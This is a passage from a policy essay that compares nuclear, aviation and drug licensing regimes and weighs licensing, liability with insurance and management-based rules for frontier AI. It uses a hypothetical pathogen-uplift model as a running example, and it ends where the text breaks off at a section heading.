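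One of the new rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It is a voluntary route for reactor designs that fit the older rules badly. In 2019, well before the executive order, Congress had told the NRC to write such a rule. Part 53 gives designers more freedom to justify their choices through risk analysis, and the NRC expects it to make licensing faster and cheaper. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell) notes that the agency dropped a requirement linked to keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, because it considered its general radiation rules sufficient. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a wider licensing overhaul, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

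The NRC has also shortened disputes. A final rule of November 2026 sets an 18-month hearing schedule for most new reactor applications and a 12-month schedule for simpler ones, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Another new rule lets companies reuse test data from reactor demonstrations run by the energy and defence departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports objections that this could bypass independent civilian review, because some of the data may be secret and the departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that its safety requirements had not changed.

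That assurance depends partly on who is left to do the reviewing. In May 2026 NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. A regulator with doubts can still refuse approval, because a deadline requires only a decision. But with fewer experts and less time, it will find it harder to develop those doubts into a case for refusal.

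### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion rule

An airliner needs three approvals. The type certificate covers the design. To get it, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA which rules apply and how it will show that it meets them, then submits drawings, analyses and the results of ground and flight tests. The production certificate covers the factory, where the FAA checks whether the company can build the same aircraft repeatedly. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines and manufacturers report defects, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

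The numerical targets apply to failures of the aircraft's systems. Engineers list the ways each system could fail, classify each failure by its worst effect and estimate how often it will happen. Failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
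| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The rules call the last level "extremely improbable". Regulators derived it from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused roughly a tenth of these, so to do no worse, a new aircraft could have one serious accident from system failures in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years of continuous flight to reach a billion hours, so manufacturers must rely on analysis instead of testing.

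To meet the rule, designers have to build in duplicates. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours is not reliable enough to control, by itself, anything that could bring down the aircraft. Two independent sensors would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the target as long as no single event disables both. The rules separately forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

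Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, according to the International Air Transport Association, an industry body. The following year was much deadlier. A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, and an Air India crash killed 260 in June. Certification has made structural and system failures rare causes of accidents, but it could not have prevented the Washington collision. Pilot training, air traffic control and independent crash investigations have also contributed greatly to the long-term improvement in safety.

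The Boeing 737 MAX already had a type certificate when two of the aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA allows Boeing to certify B737 MAX, B787 aircraft*. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a reading from one sensor. On both flights, false readings repeatedly triggered the software until the pilots lost control.

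Before doing any calculations, Boeing's engineers wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, and correct it within seconds. Boeing therefore classified such an activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. As a result, the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures didn't apply, and a design that relied on a single sensor could pass.

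The FAA was poorly placed to catch it because of delegated certification, which lets an applicant's own staff make some findings of compliance on the authority's behalf. Boeing gave the software more power during development, and an international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the system to assess it independently. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. It grounded them only after the second crash, later than China and Europe did.

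Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act gives the FAA a say over which company employees may act on its behalf, restricts delegation on new safety-critical features and requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Its effects showed when a smaller version, the 737 MAX-7, was certified in August 2026. The FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and assumptions about human performance, and required changes to the software and the engine anti-ice system. The review took almost a decade, so closer scrutiny clearly slows certification, although part of that time was spent correcting defects that a quicker review might have missed.

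Boeing has regained some of the powers the FAA had delegated to it. The FAA stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (FAA, 2026). After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the agency capped production at 38 a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing in full.

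Few regulators have compared their own checks with a company's in this way. The result supports delegating the final inspection of aircraft. It has little bearing on the mistake behind the 2018 and 2019 crashes because, as Airways points out, these certificates cover individual aircraft, not the design. Checking an aircraft against an approved drawing is much easier to standardise than judging whether a new kind of software is dangerous. Boeing also knew during the trial that the FAA was comparing the results.

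### Medicines: thalidomide, trials and "substantial evidence"

Modern drug licensing grew out of a disaster that the United States largely escaped. From 1957 companies in dozens of countries sold thalidomide as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to clear it for sale because the evidence of safety was inadequate. The law at the time let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time, so she had to keep asking for more data. The manufacturer had also given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors in the name of research, and these harmed some babies in the United States.

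In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's positive approval for new drugs, tighten the rules on experiments on people, and make companies provide "substantial evidence" that their drugs worked. The requirement to prove effectiveness was the most demanding, and it went well beyond the problem that had prompted the law, which was that thalidomide was dangerous.

A company first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. The agency has 30 days to examine these and can put the trial on hold, though it has announced a pilot scheme to speed up this stage (FDA, 2026). In Phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. In Phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment,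 usually in several hundred to several thousand patients. The company then submits all its evidence, and FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists examine it, often reanalysing the raw data.

The statute defines substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, sets out what the regulations expect, including a suitable comparison group, safeguards against bias and reliable measures of the result. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring at least two successful trials. Since 1997 the agency has also been able to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

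Requiring two trials makes it less likely that a useless drug will be approved. By convention, a trial of a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of a falsely favourable result. The chance of two independent trials both giving such a result is 0.025 × 0.025, so about 6 in 10,000 useless drugs would be approved instead of 250.

This matters more when fewer of the drugs work. Suppose 10 out of 100 drugs work, and a trial detects a working drug nine times out of ten. With one trial each, about nine good drugs and two useless ones pass, so roughly one approved drug in five is useless. With two trials, fewer than one in 100 approved drugs is useless, though one more good drug fails. If 50 of the 100 worked, a single trial would keep the useless share below 3 per cent.

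There is no comparable number for safety. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, so it can accept dangerous side effects in a cancer treatment that it would reject in a painkiller. Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 20,000 cases if 20 million people took the drug. The FDA therefore continues to oversee drugs after approval, through reports from doctors and companies, further studies, new warnings and, if necessary, withdrawal.

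Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, shows how this can fail even when the harm is not rare. The FDA approved it in 1999 after trials that had too few patients, roughly 5,000, and were mostly too short to expose a risk to the heart. A larger trial in 2000 found about four times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and the label did not carry a warning until 2002. Reports from doctors could not settle the question because many older patients have heart attacks anyway. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, when a trial against a placebo showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave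 the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Only three were later withdrawn, but about a third were either withdrawn or needed a serious new safety warning. Medicine still gives clearer evidence that licensing works than the other two industries do. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Some fail for commercial reasons, but many looked promising until a controlled trial showed otherwise. Companies would have much less reason to pay for those trials if they could sell the drug without them.

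### The drug lag and the move to one trial

This protection makes patients wait longer for new drugs. In the early 1970s, the American pharmacologist William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which useful medicines reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and had harmed patients on balance. His critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also affected other countries, and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

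The debate showed that regulators have an incentive to err on the side of caution. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face its victims in a congressional hearing, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it would have saved them. Counting delays also leaves out a commercial benefit of licensing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) argues that regulation can help innovation by giving people reason to trust new products. Delay also depends partly on resources. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that fund faster reviews, and the FDA has often approved new drugs before European regulators.

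Much of the remaining cost lies in the trials. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, estimated that one large trial costs between $30 million and $150 million and that bringing a drug to market usually takes well over seven years. Both were then running the FDA or one of its centres, and they announced that one sound trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default for approval. They argued that scientists now understand far more about how drugs act, so laboratory findings can supply much of the assurance that once came from a second trial. They also noted that two badly designed trials are no better than one.

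Draft guidance in June 2026 followed the same approach. The confirmatory evidence may come from a related disease, a similar drug or knowledge of how the drug works. Arnold & Porter think the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. The draft also takes account of the arithmetic above. The usual 2.5 per cent threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, and the FDA may accept a weaker result when earlier evidence is strong.

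Lawyers questioned whether the agency could set aside the two-trial standard altogether. One of them, Patricia Zettler, told STAT in *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that even the earlier policy had been criticized for accepting single trials too often. Single-study approvals were common well before the announcement. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that, from 2017, more approvals rested on one study than on any other number. The average time to publish results also exceeded the legal limit of one year. We can't tell from this count whether the newer drugs are less safe or effective, and having fewer studies and late results may make it harder for outsiders to find out.

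The evidence that the FDA demands under the same statutory test can also change with its leadership. Makary and Prasad, who have both since left their posts, had insisted that uniQure, a biotechnology company, run a new trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease with a sham-surgery comparison before it applied for approval. BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies* reports that under Prasad's successor, Karim Mikhail, the agency decided that the existing data were enough for a review, and uniQure applied in September 2026.

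## The case for licensing frontier AI

A licensing authority's requirements can change with its leaders, as the FDA's have, but the product stays off the market until someone other than its maker is satisfied. The economic case for giving an authority that power over frontier AI builds on *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. He asked when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make people careful and when the state should set rules in advance.

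### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell argued that regulation tends to do better than liability if officials know at least as much about the risk as the company does, if the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, if it might escape a lawsuit altogether, and if the rules are not too expensive to run. He thought that knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, because a company normally understands its own business better than an official does, and because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors must be paid every year. Inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation.

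Frontier AI is an extreme case of inability to pay. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a model that carries a 0.1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. Victims could recover no more than the firm is worth, so its expected liability is at most 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 billion but the firm's expected liability by only $50 million, so a firm that considered only money would not buy it.

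These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out some reasons the firm might be careful. Its managers and their families could also die in the catastrophe, and a larger firm has more to lose. If the firm were worth $1 trillion, its expected liability would rise to $1 billion, still only a tenth of the expected harm, and the two would be equal only if the firm were worth as much as the damage it could do.

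The developer might also never face a lawsuit. After an engineered outbreak, investigators might not discover who made the pathogen, let alone which model had helped. If they discovered both, the developer could argue that its customer would have found the same information in a textbook.

Shavell's other two conditions are harder for supporters of licensing. A developer knows its own model better than any official does. Supporters can answer that applicants must hand over much of what they know, and that governments know some things developers don't, such as which groups have tried to make biological weapons. Running costs should be limited because there would be few applicants. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier regulation to concern five to ten very large companies, only a few of which could train a frontier model, and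 only once or twice a year.

Shavell expected that the best arrangement would usually combine liability and regulation, so his argument supports adding a licence where liability alone is too weak.

### Who should judge the risk

The moral argument is that people exposed to a danger should not have to depend on the judgment of whoever profits from creating it. Unlike the economic argument, it would keep most of its force even if developers were rich enough to pay for any harm. Courts apply a similar principle when they bar a judge from hearing a case in which the judge has a stake. In the pathogen case, the developer's revenue depends on how it judges a risk to everyone else.

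Law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale develop this idea in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that laws that respond only after the damage have left many people harmed by AI with little or no recourse. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that a high-risk system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction before deploying it. The proposal covers a much wider range of systems than frontier models, including ones that affect people's jobs or credit. The part that applies to catastrophic risk is the shift in the burden of proof from the injured person to the developer.

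Licensing only partly meets the moral demand. It takes the decision away from the party that profits, and courts and legislators can review what an agency decides. But an American agency would be accepting risks on behalf of people in Nigeria or Peru, who cannot vote for the officials who oversee it. Refusing a license can also harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from research the model could have sped up, and they have as good a claim to be heard as those at risk.

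### What would need permission

Licensing proposals differ mainly in whether they require permission to train a model, use it inside the company or release it. An influential early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, treated licences as one possible means of enforcement. It noted that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that a developer may fail to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. It called for safety standards and compulsory reporting first. Developers might then need a licence to deploy the riskiest models, and perhaps to develop them.

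Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) explicitly proposed two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training begins and another before deployment. The regulator would continue to monitor the model after deployment.

In Belfield's version, licensing would develop from reporting duties. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and later submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case like those for nuclear plants. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run before it began. Controls on release would also be added in stages. Companies would share their own test results, then independent bodies would run tests as well, and finally the regulator could refuse to authorise deployment until it had seen more tests or better safeguards. To encourage companies to cooperate, the government could make cooperation a condition of access to large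 numbers of advanced chips.

A regulator that approves training runs must decide about a model before it exists. Belfield accepts this because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when someone could already steal it. He would use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger, since a company knows that figure in advance. The regulator could check for secret training runs by auditing data centres or by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run.

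A licensing scheme that covers only training and release leaves the developer free to use the model internally in between, unless the training permit restricts this. During this period, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues examined in their report on internal AI systems, a model could already be writing its developer's software or helping to design the next model. Rules on release would not cover damage done at this stage.

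Two bills introduced in the US Congress in late 2026 show how much the proposals differ. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the milder one, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, access to covered models before first releasing them and again before deploying them with substantial modifications. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

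Release would then generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could go ahead. American drug law had a similar default before 1962. Such a rule protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means that an agency with too much to review loses its veto.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer considers voluntary review inadequate. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) criticised the president's June 2026 order, which rules out mandatory licensing, as lacking "real teeth". MeriTalk reports that he also argues private testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

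The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would also control development. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently prohibit systems that surpass human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version generally covers "advanced" systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The department's head would adjust this threshold every year. Nobody could train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules.

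After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet or disabled. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for some violations. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills were still in committee in November.

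### The pathogen finding in a licence application

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case needs one licence to train its model and another to release it. Before training, it has to describe the capabilities it expects, how it will protect the model from theft and which tests it will run. Officials cannot yet know that the model may help someone make a pathogen, but they can require a test for that and settle in advance which results would call for further study. The developer would then find it much harder to explain away a bad result, because it had accepted the standard months earlier.

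After training, the developer applies for release and submits the worrying result along with its plans for filters and checks on users. Under due diligence it could leave the result out of its public report, but here it must disclose it, and officials can see the details in confidence. They have biosecurity specialists repeat the tests on a version of the model without safeguards and try to defeat the filters on the version meant for customers. They also ask how much the model adds to what a person could do with a search engine and a textbook, and whether it helps a beginner as much as a trained biologist.

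The developer cannot answer that last question from its tests. It has to run the comparison or accept a narrower licence, whereas under due diligence it could rely on its own judgement. The agency might allow access only through the company's own servers, block detailed work on dangerous organisms except for laboratories it has checked, and require a report whenever somebody gets past the filters. It would refuse a licence if no conditions seemed adequate.

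Under the American AI Security Act, the same developer would face a review of at most 60 days. A careful study with volunteers could easily take longer. The NSA could recommend that the company complete such a study before release, but if the review was still unfinished at the deadline, the model could go on sale.

Staff could still misuse an AI model that had been refused a licence, and thieves could copy it, whereas a rejected drug can sit in a warehouse without hurting anyone. The licensing rules would therefore need to include conditions on security and internal use that continued after a refusal.

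### How well does drug regulation fit AI?

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines this comparison most closely. It defines approval regulation as compulsory testing linked to a regulator's veto. The two parts strengthen each other. A company runs more tests because the regulator usually demands more proof than the company would demand of itself. It also has a reason to behave well with its current product, since it will need approval for the next one.

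They argue that prior licensing works for medicines because of conditions that frontier AI may not yet meet. A drug is a specific molecule that officials can identify, whereas an AI model can change after approval. Its developer may train it further on chemistry papers, and a customer may connect it to software that searches databases and places orders. If every change needs a new licence, the agency will receive more applications than it can handle, but if no change does, the licence will soon cover a product that nobody has tested.

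Aviation regulators already deal with a version of this problem, since major changes to an approved aircraft need further approval. The phrase "substantial modifications" in the American AI Security Act has the same purpose. But someone would have to decide what counts as substantial for a model, and engineers have much less experience with how a small change affects a model than with how a new engine affects a wing.

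Carpenter and Ezell's deeper objection is that the risks of frontier AI are more uncertain than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know that medicines often damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate its rate from trials with many patients. With frontier AI, it may be impossible to estimate the probability of a known danger, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

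Supporters of licensing can reply that uncertainty is a reason to make developers prove their models are acceptably safe, which is fair if such proof is possible. Licensing requires tests that can separate acceptable models from dangerous ones. The weaker the tests are, the more the decision depends on whether officials are cautious or friendly to developers. An agency might refuse every model, or approve every model, without being able to show that it was right.

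The risks of AI also spread differently from those of medicines. A harmful medicine mostly injures the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it. A stolen or published AI model can be used to harm people in countries where nobody applied for a licence, and a withdrawal order does not delete the copies. This strengthens the case for acting early, because regulators may be unable to correct a mistake later, but it also makes any national licence easier to get around.

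Watching the companies would be difficult too. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while nothing similar exists for AI developers. Even drug companies do not always do what regulators ask. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies attached to drugs the FDA approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell think governments could still work towards licensing by learning from experience, as the United States did with medicines. The 1906 drug law let officials remove products from the market but not block them before sale. Review before sale came only in the 1930s. For AI, regulators could use registration and reporting requirements to learn how to define a covered model and detect companies that ignore the rules. Incident reports could reveal which harms occur, and researchers could agree on common tests. Countries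 could try different rules and copy what works. Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard, and the United States did not lower its own to match.

This is a sensible programme for ordinary risks, but American drug law advanced largely through disasters. The 1938 reform followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and thalidomide prompted the next reform. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI harms might leave conditions that are hard to escape, so a government that waited to learn from them could act too late. It could gain some experience sooner by having officials review real models and record what they would have decided, before giving them the power to refuse licences.

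### Feasibility, concentration and capture

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling. An authority might be able to monitor the handful of companies that can afford to build such a model today, but not everyone who will be able to in a few years. They also argue that licensing would concentrate AI in a few approved companies. If most of the world's applications ran on the same two or three models, a single flaw could affect all of them.

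Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), recommends making society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. For the pathogen case, that might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks earlier. These measures would also help against an attacker who used no AI, which is an advantage over a licence.

Belfield argues that licensing is feasible because training frontier models takes ever more computation. By his figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times more computation to train than GPT-2, and another increase of that size is possible by 2030. Only giant companies could then afford the largest runs, which would need data centres too big to hide. He admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made such concentrations of chips unnecessary.

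The two sides are partly talking about different models. A regulator may be able to supervise the largest models at any given time, but the danger in the pathogen case comes from a particular capability, which will get cheaper. Licensing would then delay the spread of that capability but not stop it. The delay could still help if governments used it to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

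Choosing the threshold for licensing is difficult. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would already exceed the starting threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As computing became cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover more companies each year, including smaller ones. If the authority raised the threshold to exempt them, a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below it. A threshold based on tested capabilities would avoid this, but the regulator would need reliable tests and could not apply them before training.

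Licensing also creates a regulator that companies can try to capture, so that it serves the industry it supervises, as happened in Japan before Fukushima. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and critics suspected that he wanted to keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable whatever his motives were, because a company that can afford a large compliance department may gain from rules that a smaller rival cannot meet. An AI agency would also have to recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for the companies they would supervise or hope to later.

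Supporters of licensing can point out that due diligence avoids capture only because it leaves the decision with the company. Even a partly captured agency might stop the worst applications. But a captured agency can also do harm, by giving the public false confidence in an approved model and giving the developer a licence to show in court. Congress could limit the danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, letting outsiders challenge them, and stating that a licence is no defence against liability. These measures would not entirely prevent capture, and the published reasons would have to leave out details useful to an attacker.

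### Open weights and foreign developers

Open-weight models are hard to license because publication can't be reversed. If the agency later discovers a danger, there is nobody it can order to switch the model off. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further, so the agency would have to judge what the model could do without them. For a model like the one in the pathogen case, licensing could amount to a ban on publishing the weights, even if the agency would let the developer offer the same model through its own servers.

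Defenders of open models object that this sacrifices benefits. Researchers can study the weights directly, small companies can build on them without paying a larger competitor, and users don't depend on a supplier that may change its terms. The objection is strong for most models but weaker for one with a capability that could kill large numbers of people, because exempting published weights from licensing would restrict only the developers who keep some control over their users, not those who give it up.

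A foreign developer could publish the same capability without an American agency's approval, so critics conclude that a US licence would handicap American companies while leaving the danger in place. However, foreign drug makers apply to the FDA because they want American customers, and foreign AI companies that sell access to their models could likewise be required to get a licence before selling to Americans. That requirement would not constrain a laboratory that gave its weights away.

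To deal with this, Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and that countries without certified rules be barred from importing the most advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear industry's controlled goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. He expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. A country that made its own advanced chips would also have less reason to join.

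Foreign competition reduces what a national licence can achieve, and how much depends on how far ahead the licensed companies are. If American developers were on course to reach a dangerous capability a year before anyone else, refusing them a licence would delay its arrival by at most about a year. If foreign models already had the capability, a refusal would achieve almost nothing.

### Free speech and slow rulemaking

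In the United States, a developer that was refused a licence could argue that the government had violated its freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something until an official approves it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this obstacle is manageable because the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it did protect the weights, they expect courts to accept approval regulation as an administrative restraint with adequate legal safeguards.

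The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program. A federal district court treated the program's source code as speech. As Mark and Scher explain, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version a machine runs, and weights resemble object code more than source code because nobody can read them as an argument. Their reading is plausible but far from certain. The appeals panel still found the licensing scheme for source code unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials no firm deadline and provided too little judicial review. The full appeals court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding.

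The precedent suggests that an AI licensing law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it gave officials clear criteria and short deadlines and let developers appeal quickly. But a strict deadline helps a developer most when the evidence is difficult and the agency needs longer to understand it.

Mark and Scher regard slow rulemaking as a greater obstacle than free speech. American courts expect Congress to authorise an agency clearly before it decides questions of great economic and political importance, so an existing agency could not simply start licensing models. Once it had the authority, it would normally have to propose each rule, collect and respond to comments, and defend the result in court. By the time it finished, developers might be selling models that the rule did not anticipate. Congress could reduce the delay by writing the main duties into the statute and letting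 the agency update technical details quickly.

A statute has its own problems with definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before introducing the bill, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, refers to systems that surpass humans across most fields. A developer facing prison would need to know which of these definitions its next model was likely to meet, and that could depend on how somebody counted the fields.

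### Strict liability with insurance

Opponents of licensing can also propose strict liability, which does not require officials to predict the future. A developer would pay for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The developer could choose whatever safeguards work best. If the law also required insurance, a developer could not escape paying by having too little money, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for a dangerous model.

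For moderate harms, due diligence may well be better than licensing. It uses the developer's knowledge, which was Shavell's main reason for preferring liability, and it does not delay harmless products. It also applies to dangers that no licensing official thought of.

For the largest harms, insurance narrows the gap in the worked example but does not close it. Suppose the law made the $100 billion firm buy $500 billion of cover. If the firm ran a 0.1 per cent risk every year, a fair premium would be $500 million a year. The firm would also face an expected loss of $100 million from its own assets, bringing its annual cost to $600 million, against an expected harm of $10 billion. Covering the full $10 trillion would take far more capital than the world's reinsurers hold. Insurers would also have to set the price without any record of similar losses, so they would need much the same evidence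 about the model as a licensing agency.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested a way to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages they could not afford. When a developer causes a smaller accident through conduct that could have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for that risk. The developer would then pay while it still had the money and the victims were still alive to sue.

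The damages needed depend on how common the smaller accidents are. If the firm in the example had a 10 per cent chance of such an accident, a court would have to award $100 billion each time, everything the firm owns, to make the expected cost $10 billion. If the accidents were rarer, the firm could not pay the necessary award. Weil's proposal could therefore improve incentives a great deal where frequent, recognisable warnings would precede a catastrophe, but it would do much less where the first serious accident might also be the worst.

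The nuclear industry already combines the two approaches. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has made American reactor owners contribute to accident compensation, now through private insurance and a shared industry fund that together provide roughly $16 billion. The Act also caps their liability, because with unlimited liability companies would not build reactors and insurers would not cover them. Reactor owners still need a licence from the NRC.

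## The case for binding management rules with outside review

A government that finds licensing too slow and liability too late can still require companies to manage catastrophic risk. It can also have outsiders review their work, so that companies aren't the only ones judging whether they have done enough.

### Which industries suit management rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out a theory of when management rules work. Rules that prescribe equipment suit industries with similar firms and stable technology, because one good solution will fit nearly every firm. Limits on results suit dangers that officials can measure easily. Both kinds of rule work badly if firms vary widely or change quickly and nobody can measure the result in time. The regulator can then draw on firms' own knowledge by requiring them to plan.

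American meat plants met these conditions. Government inspectors judged carcasses by sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results could arrive after a plant had shipped the meat. The plants' products also varied widely, from raw mince to meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture ordered each plant to identify the hazards in its own process, find the points where it could control them, set a limit at each point and record whether it stayed within the limit.

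Frontier AI fits the theory less well. The few companies that build the models use broadly similar methods, so they vary much less than food plants do. But those methods change within months, and Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a form of variety. Officials also cannot keep a running total for a rare catastrophe, as they can for factory emissions. The theory therefore supports management rules for frontier AI mainly because the technology changes fast.

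### Making a company act on its plan

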